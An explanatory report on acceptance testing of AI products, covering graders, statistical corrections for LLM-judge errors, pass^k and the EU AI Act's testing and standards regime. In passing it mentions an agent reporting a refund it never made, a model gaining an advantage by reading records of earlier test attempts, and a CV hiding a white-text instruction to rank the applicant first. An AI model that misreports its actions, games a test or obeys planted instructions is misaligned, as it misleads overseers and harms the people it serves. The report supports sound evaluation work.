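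The team then writes criteria. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a reply. It also recommends testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. For example, if all the airline's test passengers had missed their flights, the assistant could get a perfect score by refusing everyone.

Each criterion needs a grader, which can be code, another language model or a person. Anthropic recommends code where possible and language models where the check needs flexibility, with people validating the results. One of its examples is a support agent handling a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund within a limit and finished within ten turns. It also checks that the company's records contain the refund, because an agent can report a refund it hasn't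 made. A language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly.

The airline's own criteria might look like this:

| Criterion | Grader | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant promises no refund that the policy excludes | Language model, with a clerk marking a sample | Wrong promises in under 1% of conversations |
| It tells passengers when a refund is due | Language model, with a clerk marking a sample | At least 95% of such conversations |
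| It pays nothing before confirming the booking | Code that reads the payment records | No failures |
| It still handles the cases that the team has already fixed | Code or language model, depending on the case | At least 98% of runs |

Anthropic separates hard tasks, which an agent mostly fails at first, from regression tests, which it should pass nearly every time. The team can use low scores on the hard tasks to see where to improve the agent, while a drop on the regression tests is a reason to block the release.

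Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argue in *AI Assurance* that a check before release is not enough, because a provider can update a model without telling the companies that use it. The airline therefore needs to keep running its tests after release, read a sample of live conversations, and turn new failures into tests. It can't rely on complaints alone, because while a passenger who never receives a promised refund will probably complain, one whom the assistant wrongly refuses may never learn of the mistake.

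### Criteria that change during grading

People often change their criteria once they start marking outputs. The main source is a small study, *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). The paper presents EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes several possible graders for each. The user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the graders that agree best with those marks.

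Nine practitioners who had built language-model products tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. Their task used a language model to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they accepted those in which most of the items were proper nouns.

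Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people working briefly on a task that most of them had not chosen. An airline with a written refund policy may start with firmer criteria. The researchers doubt that the criteria would have stopped changing with more time, because participants were adapting them to the model's outputs, much as teachers revise a marking scheme when they see their pupils' mistakes. But the researchers did not test this, and they acknowledge that participants had little time to repeat the process.

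Criteria drift can turn a failed acceptance test into a pass. Suppose the assistant says "You should be able to get your money back" in four of 299 test conversations and makes no clearer promises. If the airline's clerk decides after seeing these replies that the phrase is only a guess, the same assistant passes a test it would otherwise have failed.

The airline can avoid this by using two sets of conversations. The team revises its criteria freely while marking the first set, then stops changing them and uses the second set to decide whether to release the new version. If the team finds a new kind of failure in the second set, it can add a criterion for the next version, or hold back the release if the failure is serious. To compare the new version with an old one, the team has to mark the old version's replies again under the new criteria.

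### The Singapore pilot

Testers of real products have also found it hard to settle their criteria. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed language-model applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how they tested the applications. Sixteen of the applications were already in use, though seven of these were only trial versions or limited to selected users. Twelve of the 17 applications had a person involved in their work.

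Participants struggled to define a good answer when the output was free text. A common measure of a summary's completeness gives every fact equal weight, but a summary of a colonoscopy report may be useless if it leaves out the number of polyps. A "faithfulness" score can mean that the source supports a statement, or only that the source does not contradict it. These examples show that experts had to interpret a standard measure before testers could use it, though they do not show criteria drifting during marking.

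Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Only five used standard benchmarks, mainly for general risks such as toxic content. Most testers used a few hundred cases, but two firms used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many of the exercises took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

Changi Airport's testers measured how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered. At Changi General Hospital, an application extracts facts from medical reports and recommends follow-up care. The testers first compared its final output with an expert's. They then checked the extracted facts separately and used code to work out what the medical guideline recommended for those facts. These extra checks can show whether the application misread the report or misapplied the guideline.

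The report's statistical advice is less reliable. In a guest article, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI claims that testers need about 10,000 prompts to catch a failure that occurs on 0.01% of prompts with 99.99% confidence. The zero-failure rule gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, testers would have only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure.

The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) records that the foundation and its parent authority launched a successor to the pilot in July 2025. By May 2026 the successor had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Singapore also announced a programme to accredit testing firms, as pilot participants had requested. Accreditation may make the firms' methods more consistent, but each product would still have its own criteria.

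### Correcting for a grader's errors

In the pilot, language models graded outputs for 13 or 14 of the 17 applications, and people did so for about as many; the report's text and table give different exact numbers. Companies use language models because people can't read thousands of replies before every release, but the models also make grading mistakes.

Suppose the refund assistant makes a wrong promise in 2% of conversations. The airline's grader catches 80% of the wrong promises but also flags 5% of the good conversations. In 10,000 conversations, the grader catches 160 of the 200 wrong promises and flags 490 of the 9,800 good conversations. It therefore reports 650 failures, or 6.5%, and about three-quarters of them are false alarms.

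If θ is the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the grader catches and f the share of good conversations that it flags, the reported rate r is

r = sθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (r − f) / (s − f).

For the airline, this is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for language-model graders. To estimate s and f, people mark a sample of conversations and compare their verdicts with the grader's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval because the estimates of s and f are uncertain.

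The uncertainty can be large when failures are rare. If the airline's grader flags 6% of good conversations instead of 5%, a reported rate of 6.5% means a true rate of 0.7%, which meets the 1% criterion. If it flags 4%, the true rate is 3.3%. Clerks would have to mark about 1,800 good conversations to estimate the share the grader flags to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. With that many marks, the airline could judge the assistant without the grader.

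The grader saves more work if the airline can reuse the same estimates of s and f for later releases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this is possible in principle if the grader's error rates stay the same when the model changes. But s could fall without anyone noticing if a new model phrases its promises more vaguely. The airline would need to know only s if a clerk read every conversation the grader flags and removed the false alarms. That would leave 160 confirmed failures in 10,000 conversations, or 1.6%, and dividing by an s of 0.8 gives 2% again.

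Weak graders make the correction less stable because the difference between s and f is small, and dividing by it magnifies any error. In one of Shankar and colleagues' tests, on summaries of medical calls, the set of graders EvalGen chose caught 33% of the bad outputs and failed 10% of the good ones. With those graders, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate would change the corrected rate by more than four points. Those graders date from 2024, but *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language-model grader for transaction agents in live use caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns.

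A grader that misses this much can make a bad assistant look safe. Suppose the airline uses the zero-failure test of 299 conversations with a grader that catches a fifth of the wrong promises and raises no false alarms. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 55% of the time instead of 5%. The airline would need about 1,500 conversations to bring that risk down to 5%, and that number is enough only if the grader misses failures at random. If the grader never flags one kind of wrong promise, a longer test won't help, and only people reading the conversations will find the problem.

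Graders written in code can be wrong too. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 model at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of research tasks. A researcher found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and ran the model with less restrictive software around it, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic therefore advises teams to read transcripts of the test runs before they trust a score.

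### Success on every attempt

People who use a product repeatedly can run into frequent failures even when its average success rate is high. If an agent does a task correctly 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. For a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it needs a success rate of about 98.7% per attempt.

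Engineers write the chance that all k attempts succeed as pass^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds as pass@k. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, pass@8 is almost 100%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run eight versions of a program and keep one that works. Passengers asking about refunds can't compare eight answers, so Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that serve customers.

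The 43% also holds only if every task has the same success rate. An assistant that always answers the same nine questions out of ten correctly and always gets the tenth wrong averages 90% too, but it answers 90% of the questions correctly eight times in a row. The airline can tell the two cases apart by asking each question several times. If the assistant always fails the same question, the airline might correct one instruction or send that question to a clerk, whereas an assistant with a 90% success rate on every question could fail on any of them.

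Repeated attempts also have to start from the same conditions. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading files that recorded its previous attempts. An assistant that remembered earlier test conversations could likewise seem more reliable than it would be with a new passenger.

### Whether passing predicts fewer failures

A team that tests against its own criteria can decide whether to release a product without measuring the model's ability on any scale. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) draw on their work on coding agents at Google to describe developers who instead run a large benchmark and see the overall score move by a few percentage points without knowing why. Mullen and Gunderman find that tests of particular behaviours are often a better guide to whether an agent does what its developers expect.

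Local tests can also miss changes that developers did not have in mind when they wrote them. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, which makes code-review software. Qodo's tests used single requests, so they did not show how much better Claude Opus 4.5 was at longer tasks, and the company was unimpressed until it built new tests.

These accounts give little evidence that products which pass such tests fail less often in use. Anthropic supports its advice with examples from its own teams and customers, but it doesn't compare failure rates with and without the tests. It also sells the models that many of these companies use. The organisers of the Singapore pilot chose not to see the test results, so their report has no failure rates to compare with later performance.

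Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, write that most existing approaches to evaluating AI systems lack empirical evidence that they are usable and effective. They call an approach effective if using it causes the intended results, such as finding a system's problems. Their own method includes interviews and a review of how a company built its system. They tried it on two systems, discussed it with six experts, and found early signs that it identifies problems. They did not try to show that a better development process leads to better outcomes, which they say would take long studies across different fields.

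Blocking releases makes this evidence harder to collect, because the airline can't find out whether a version that failed would have done worse with passengers than the ones that passed. It can still check its forecasts for the versions it releases. Suppose the test gives a rate of 0.6%, and a clerk then finds 30 wrong promises in 2,000 randomly chosen live conversations. The actual rate is about 1.5%, so the test questions were probably too easy or passengers have started asking different ones. If failing a criterion does no harm, as with a limit on conversation length, the airline could also give a version that failed to a few passengers and see whether they complain more.

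## How does the EU AI Act use acceptance testing?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates most AI systems according to their intended use. Providers of chatbots such as the airline's refund assistant must let users know that they are talking to a machine, but they don't have to show how often the chatbot is right. When preparing the law, the European Commission estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no obligations.

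The Act sets much stricter rules for tools that rank job applicants, because it lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. For example, a company might sell a tool that ranks applicants for call-centre jobs in Ireland from their CVs, with a recruiter then deciding whom to interview. Before selling the tool, the company must test it against pass marks, gather evidence that it meets the Act's requirements and add a CE marking, which also appears on toys and medical devices. These duties begin on 2 December 2027.

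### Intended purpose and pass marks

The company, which the Act calls the provider, starts by stating the tool's intended purpose. The definition, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the instructions, technical documentation and any sales material. The intended purpose is close to the context of use in an acceptance test. Because sales material counts, the company can't test the tool only on call-centre applicants while telling customers that it works for any job.

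The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A tool intended to rank call-centre applicants therefore performs badly if it ranks them badly, even if the model it is built on is excellent at general reasoning.

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to manage risks throughout the tool's life. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, the tool might rank suitable women below equally suitable men, or a recruiter might reject the bottom half of the list unread. The provider must reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls where appropriate for those it cannot eliminate, and give the employer the information needed to use the tool properly.

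Before the tool goes on the market, the provider must also test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to its purpose. These are acceptance criteria in all but name. Article 9 contains no numbers, so the company might choose these:

| Metric | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Share of suitable applicants whom the tool ranks in the top half | At least 90% |
| Difference in that share between men and women | Under 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence |
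| Share of CVs that move between halves when only the name changes | Under 1%, with 95% confidence |

The company also needs a rule for who counts as suitable, such as the agreed verdict of two experienced recruiters. The third criterion works like the airline's test, so the tool would pass if 299 randomly chosen CVs all stayed in the same half after the name on each was changed.

The second criterion is more demanding. If the test includes 300 suitable men and 300 suitable women, and the tool puts about 90% of each group in the top half, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points. The company could claim that the true difference is under 5 points only if the measured difference was under about 1 point. With 1,000 of each, it could make the same claim with a measured difference of almost 3 points.

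The company has to set its thresholds before testing, so it can't lower them after seeing the results. But it doesn't have to file them with an authority first, so an inspector would depend on the company's own records to find out when it set them.

Testing for ethnic bias is also difficult because EU law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps an exception for providers that cannot effectively detect or correct bias with other data, including synthetic data. These providers must delete the data on ethnic origin once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends. The company may therefore have to collect such data again to repeat the test after changing the tool.

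### Accuracy and measurement

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. For the ranking tool, robustness would include handling a badly scanned CV. Cybersecurity would include resisting an instruction to rank an applicant first that the applicant has hidden in white text.

The article does not define "appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and in the corresponding ones for general-purpose models.

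The provider must declare the tool's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. An employer can use these figures to compare two tools only if both providers measured the same thing in the same way. If one provider declares 92% and the other 88%, the first may have tested its tool on CVs that were easier to judge.

Under Article 15(2), the Commission is to address this problem by encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with organisations such as metrology authorities, which oversee weights and measures. Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to EU laws on measuring instruments, which cover shop scales and petrol pumps. An inspector can check a scale with a weight known to be one kilogram, but there is no such reference for measuring suitability for a call-centre job.

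The Act relies on both acceptance testing and measurement. Providers decide whether a system is fit for a specific purpose, but they need common methods to make their results comparable. Article 15(2) gives only limited support to the measurement view, because an agreed way of counting ranking errors would satisfy it without any estimate of a latent ability.

### Self-assessment and documents

The tool's conformity assessment covers requirements in seven articles of the Act, and testing provides only part of the evidence for them.

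| Article | Requirement | Likely evidence for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | A list of risks and measures, and tests against the pass marks |
| 10 | Data quality | Records of where the CVs came from and checks for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | A file describing the tool and how the company built and tested it |
| 12 | Record-keeping | A demonstration that the tool logs its use |
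| 13 | Information for employers | Instructions that include the declared accuracy |
| 14 | Human oversight | Controls that let a recruiter overrule the ranking, perhaps tried out with recruiters |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test results |

Under *Article 43*, the provider of a recruitment tool carries out the conformity assessment itself. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires the provider to verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, examine the technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements, and verify that its design process and its plans for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

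None of these checks requires a new test. The company's earlier results count towards them because the documentation must include those results, with test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. The quality management system, the company's written procedures for running its work, must also specify which tests the company carries out and how often.

Some biometric systems need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, unless their providers have fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's common specifications. In that case, the providers may assess the systems themselves. Under the European Commission's text of *Annex VII*, the notified body also starts with the quality management system and the documents. It can access the test data and ask for more tests. If the provider's tests don't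 satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can examine the trained model only when necessary, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

Companies could easily reduce such an assessment to checking that the right files exist. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no items such as whether the provider has completed and recorded its robustness test reports. A provider could answer yes even if the reports described a bad result or an easy test.

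Testing alone would not be enough either, because even a large sample of rankings would not show whether the company had obtained its CVs lawfully, or whether it would notice if the tool deteriorated after sale. Documents can provide evidence of both, but the company that wants to sell the tool writes and assesses them itself.

Once the company is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds a digital CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. The marking is the company's own statement that the tool meets the requirements. Authorities would normally look at the tool only after it was on the market, if at all, but an employer could mistake the marking for a regulator's approval. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to recruitment tools without new legislation. It would have to consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether the notified bodies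 have enough capacity.

### Changes after the assessment

The provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it affects the tool's compliance with the requirements. A change of intended purpose also counts.

If the company adapts the tool to rank applicants for nursing jobs, it has to assess the tool again. It is less clear whether replacing the language model inside the tool requires a new assessment. An engineer would rerun every test after that change. Under the Act, the company would have to decide whether it had planned the change and whether the change affected compliance. It could hardly judge the effect on compliance without testing.

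When a system continues to learn after sale, the Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the documentation. If the tool learns from recruiters' decisions, the company could describe the permitted changes and the tests that each new version must pass. A well-written plan would turn one acceptance test into a series, but a vague plan might let the tool change a great deal without being reassessed.

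An employer can also become the provider of a high-risk system. If it sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, it changes the chatbot's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then describe the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give technical access for testing where relevant. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer may then have to test the chatbot without the original provider's help.

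### The standards and the delay

The Act contains no pass marks and few test methods. Its drafters left much of this detail to harmonised standards, which the Commission asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write. If a published standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission can cite it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Once it is cited, Article 40 requires authorities to presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers. Providers can ignore the standard, but they must then show compliance another way.

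The standards are late. A 2025 presentation published by the Council of the European Union attributes the delay partly to the novelty of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the usual final vote on a delayed standard if an earlier enquiry among national members went well. They would leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that speeding up could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

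The most advanced standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. Its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so the standard seems not to have used the shortcut. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as a harmonised standard in force since 14 October, but the June catalogue entry still marked it as not harmonised. Publication alone does not create the presumption of conformity.

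The standard closest to Article 9, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was further behind. National members received a draft for comment in May. So the organisations have made more progress on how a company should organise its work than on how it should judge a product's risks.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties largely because of these delays. The rules for uses such as employment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once standards and other help were available, with these dates as the latest possible start. Lawmakers fixed the dates instead, so the duties will begin then even if the standards are still missing.

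Another reason the Omnibus gives is the delay in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. It temporarily lets notified bodies that already assess products under other EU safety laws assess the AI in those products too, if the authorities have checked their competence and independence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This suggests that lawmakers did not expect enough bodies to complete the new procedure in time. The provider of the ranking tool is unaffected, because it does its own assessment whether or not standards and notified bodies are available.

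The company might even avoid the duties for years. If it puts the tool on the market before December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Software companies update their products often, so few may keep this exemption for long, but the rule gives them a reason to put off improvements.

### Who decides which risks are acceptable

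Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable". In practice the provider makes this judgement, using any standards that exist. The maker of a ranking tool can't derive a limit from its own losses, as the airline can, because the applicants bear most of the harm when the tool fails.

Critics of the Act's reliance on standards object that a technical committee cannot settle such questions. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and recruiters rate 500 of the men and 400 of the women suitable. A tool that shortlisted exactly those applicants would choose 50% of the men and 40% of the women. To shortlist 45% of each group, it would have to leave out 50 men the recruiters rated suitable and include 50 women they did not.

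An engineer can measure how far a tool departs from either goal, but testing can't show which goal is right. That depends partly on whether the recruiters' ratings were fair to women and partly on what employers owe applicants, so a committee that wrote one of the goals into a standard would be making social policy.

So the committee's membership and openness also matter. A complaint to the European Ombudsman describes questions put to the Commission in December 2024, and at a meeting in January 2025, about the transparency of CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on their AI committee.

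Defenders can reply that the standards are not decisive, because elected lawmakers set the requirements, the Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and providers can show compliance in another way. CEN-CENELEC also points out that the enquiry stage is open to all national members and stakeholders. A standard can avoid the value judgement by prescribing a procedure. For example, it might require the provider to state which groups it compared, which goal it chose and why, and how large a difference it would accept.

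This reply addresses the objection that committees would make social policy, but it leaves the decision with the provider. Two ranking tools could both carry the CE marking even if one provider tolerated a difference of 2 percentage points between men and women and the other tolerated 10. Discrimination law still limits employers, but applicants have to suspect discrimination before invoking it. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also discusses a need for further guidance and legislation to keep the Act's safeguards proportionate. If the Commission or the legislature set a maximum difference for recruitment tools, someone accountable to voters would have made the choice, and engineers could use that maximum as a pass mark.

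### General-purpose models

The language model inside the ranking tool has no single intended purpose, so it comes under different rules, which have applied since August 2025. The strictest of these apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. This definition compares models, so it assumes that their capabilities can be ordered in some way. The threshold also rises as the most advanced models improve.

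To avoid measuring every model, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and about 1.02 × 10²⁵ to train on 17 trillion, which exceeds it.

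Computing power is a rough stand-in for capability, because developers can use better data and methods to build a more capable model with the same amount. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, taking into account factors such as its autonomy and use of tools. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold.

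Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, such as red teaming, but the article sets no pass mark.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments published in 2025, provides a method for choosing one. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they define tiers based on the model's capabilities, and may add other measures such as its tendency to behave in certain ways. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

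For cyberattacks, a developer might define one tier as a model that can help a beginner carry out a known attack, and a higher tier as a model that can break into a well-defended network unaided. The developer then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and goes ahead with developing or releasing the model only if it is. Like the maker of the ranking tool, the developer chooses its own criteria.

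| | Ranking tool | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Intended purpose | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the provider has to show | The tool performs consistently for its purpose and meets the requirements | It has assessed and reduced the systemic risks |
| Who chooses the pass mark | The provider, guided by any standards | The developer, following the Code if it has signed |
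| Legal effect of following the standard or Code | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission has cited the standard | No presumption of conformity, but evidence of compliance |

Signatories to the Code make an acceptance decision that depends on a latent quantity, the model's capability. The maker of the ranking tool can count how many suitable applicants the tool puts in the top half, but a model's developer has to infer from exercises whether the model can break into well-defended networks, because it cannot count break-ins that no one has attempted yet.

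The Code therefore requires a safety margin, which must allow for weak evaluations and for improvements after the test. For example, a developer might decide that a model reaches the higher tier if it completes half of a set of realistic intrusion exercises. If the model completes 35%, but the developer thinks better tools could add another 20 percentage points, then with an adequate margin the developer would treat the model as having reached the tier. To choose the size of the margin, the developer has to estimate what the model could do under untested conditions.

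## Why do measurement researchers reject acceptance testing as a replacement?

Measurement researchers generally accept that buyers should test a system for its intended use, but they object to the idea that such tests make measurement unnecessary. Although they usually criticise benchmarks rather than acceptance tests, their arguments also apply when an airline wants its refund assistant to do more than avoid wrong promises. If the airline also requires the assistant to "treat customers fairly", its testers can't count fair conversations until someone decides what makes a conversation fair, and managers, passengers and consumer groups may disagree about that.

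### From a broad concept to a number

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published for social scientists in 2001.

| Level | What it contains | Example for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the meanings people attach to a word | Applying the same rules to everyone, making equally few mistakes with everyone, being courteous, allowing for hardship |
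| Systematised concept | One explicit definition, linked to things people can observe | The assistant wrongly refuses refunds equally often to passengers who write fluent English and to those who don't |
| Measurement instruments | The tools and procedures that produce the numbers | Test conversations from both groups, marking instructions for clerks, and a rule for calculating the difference |
| Measurements | The resulting numbers | Wrongful refusals of 2% for fluent writers and 6% for the others |

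The airline's definition of "fair" can decide whether the assistant passes. Suppose 90% of the passengers who are owed refunds write fluent English, and the assistant wrongly refuses 2% of them and 6% of the rest. If "fair" means that the answer stays the same when testers change only the passenger's name, the assistant may pass easily, because the difference comes from how passengers phrase their requests. If it means wrongly refusing under 3% of all passengers who are owed refunds, the assistant passes with 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6% = 2.4%. If it means a gap of under 2 percentage points between the groups, the assistant fails, because the gap is 4 points.

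An acceptance test for fairness therefore already involves a definition, an instrument and measurements. If the airline doesn't write the definition down, the clerks who mark the conversations will each use their own. Wallach and colleagues find this problem in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks of stereotyping. The crowdworkers who helped build them had only broad definitions, and could disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group was a stereotype.

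Keeping the definition separate from the instrument also lets more people take part. A passengers' association could criticise a definition in plain English, but would find it much harder to criticise a grader's code. The separation helps testers locate faults too. In an example from Wallach and colleagues, text that demeans social groups is measured by counting certain kinds of phrases, such as comparisons with animals. Someone might notice that the definition leaves out slurs, and an audit might find a bug that leaves one kind of phrase out of the total, but fixing the bug would not add slurs to the definition.

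Software engineers should find this familiar because they separate a specification from the program that implements it. Wallach and colleagues compare their framework with IBM's separation of the logical structure of its System/360 computers from their physical construction.

Wallach and colleagues also list several kinds of evidence about validity. The airline could compare its fairness results with an independent audit by experienced clerks, and check that the results don't simply reflect how polite the assistant is. It could see whether passengers who receive unfair replies complain more often. It should also consider the consequences of using the test. A supplier could close the gap between 2% and 6% by wrongly refusing more of the fluent writers, which would satisfy the definition without helping any passengers. Wallach and colleagues concede that there is no definitive answer to how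 much evidence is enough, but they want more when the stakes are high.

This argument works against an engineer who would leave "fair" undefined, but it doesn't show that the airline needs a scale of ability. Wallach and colleagues use "measurement" broadly enough to include sorting things into categories, so an engineer who counts wrong promises is already measuring in their sense.

### How far a claim goes beyond the test

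*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts with whatever claim someone wants to make. It distinguishes claims about criteria, which people can observe directly, from claims about constructs, which they can't. For example, accuracy on questions from a linear algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. Unlike acceptance criteria, these criteria don't need pass marks.

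The further a claim is from what was tested, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues consider solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems reasonable evidence that a system can also answer the textbook questions, but much weaker evidence of human-level reasoning, which includes common sense and adaptability. Even the first inference needs checking, because the olympiad is a competition for school pupils and does not require linear algebra.

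The airline could make claims at several distances from its refund test.

| Claim about the assistant | What the airline has to show besides the test result |
|---|---|
| It makes wrong promises in under 1% of refund conversations | The test covers the kinds of refund conversation that passengers have |
| It does equally well with Spanish-speaking passengers | The result carries over to the new setting |
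| It rarely makes wrong promises about baggage | Results on refunds predict results on baggage |
| It reasons well about airline policies | The test captures reasoning and little else, and agrees with other tests of reasoning |

The first claim covers only the tested task. Salaudeen and colleagues say that construct validity is then "trivially satisfied", because the evaluator has measured exactly what the claim is about. This is a substantial concession to acceptance testing. They suggest that construct validity may be satisfied so easily because someone has already done the hard work of defining the concept. The airline did this when it decided what counts as a wrong promise, but it has not yet done so for fairness.

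The test still has to cover the relevant cases, the result has to hold in the setting where passengers will use the assistant, and the pass mark has to suit the context. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that with an unsuitable pass mark, even a perfectly measured property can support an invalid claim. A 1% limit that makes sense when a wrong promise costs €200 would not make sense at €20,000.

They also allow evaluators to predict one observable result from another without explaining the connection. If refund results reliably predicted baggage results, the airline could rely on that prediction even if nobody knew which ability produced both. But it would need data from many assistants to establish this. With ten assistants and a correlation of 0.6 between the two results, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, which is compatible with no relationship.

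Without such data, the airline would have to infer policy reasoning from the refund results and then infer baggage performance from policy reasoning. These inferences require what psychologists call a nomological network, a map of how abilities relate to one another and to observable results. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI evaluation lacks one. Engineers therefore have good reason to keep their claims close to what they tested when they can.

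### Comparing products and years

Separate acceptance tests can also be hard to combine. Suppose a second airline tests an assistant of its own.

| | First airline | Second airline |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong promises in routine conversations | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Wrong promises in conversations about missed flights | 12% | 9% |
| Share of conversations about missed flights | 5% | 10% |
| Wrong promises overall | 0.79% | 0.99% |

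The second assistant makes wrong promises less often in both kinds of conversation, but its overall rate is worse because its passengers ask about missed flights more often. If both airlines publish the separate rates, anyone can work out that the second assistant would make wrong promises in about 0.55% of the first airline's conversations. But if one airline counts "You should be able to get your money back" as a promise and the other doesn't, no calculation from the published rates will make them comparable.

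The same problem arises in comparisons between years. If an airline reports 0.9% one year and 0.6% the next, the assistant may have improved or the clerks may have become more lenient. Wallach and colleagues argue that explicit definitions make it easier to see when two measurements are comparable.

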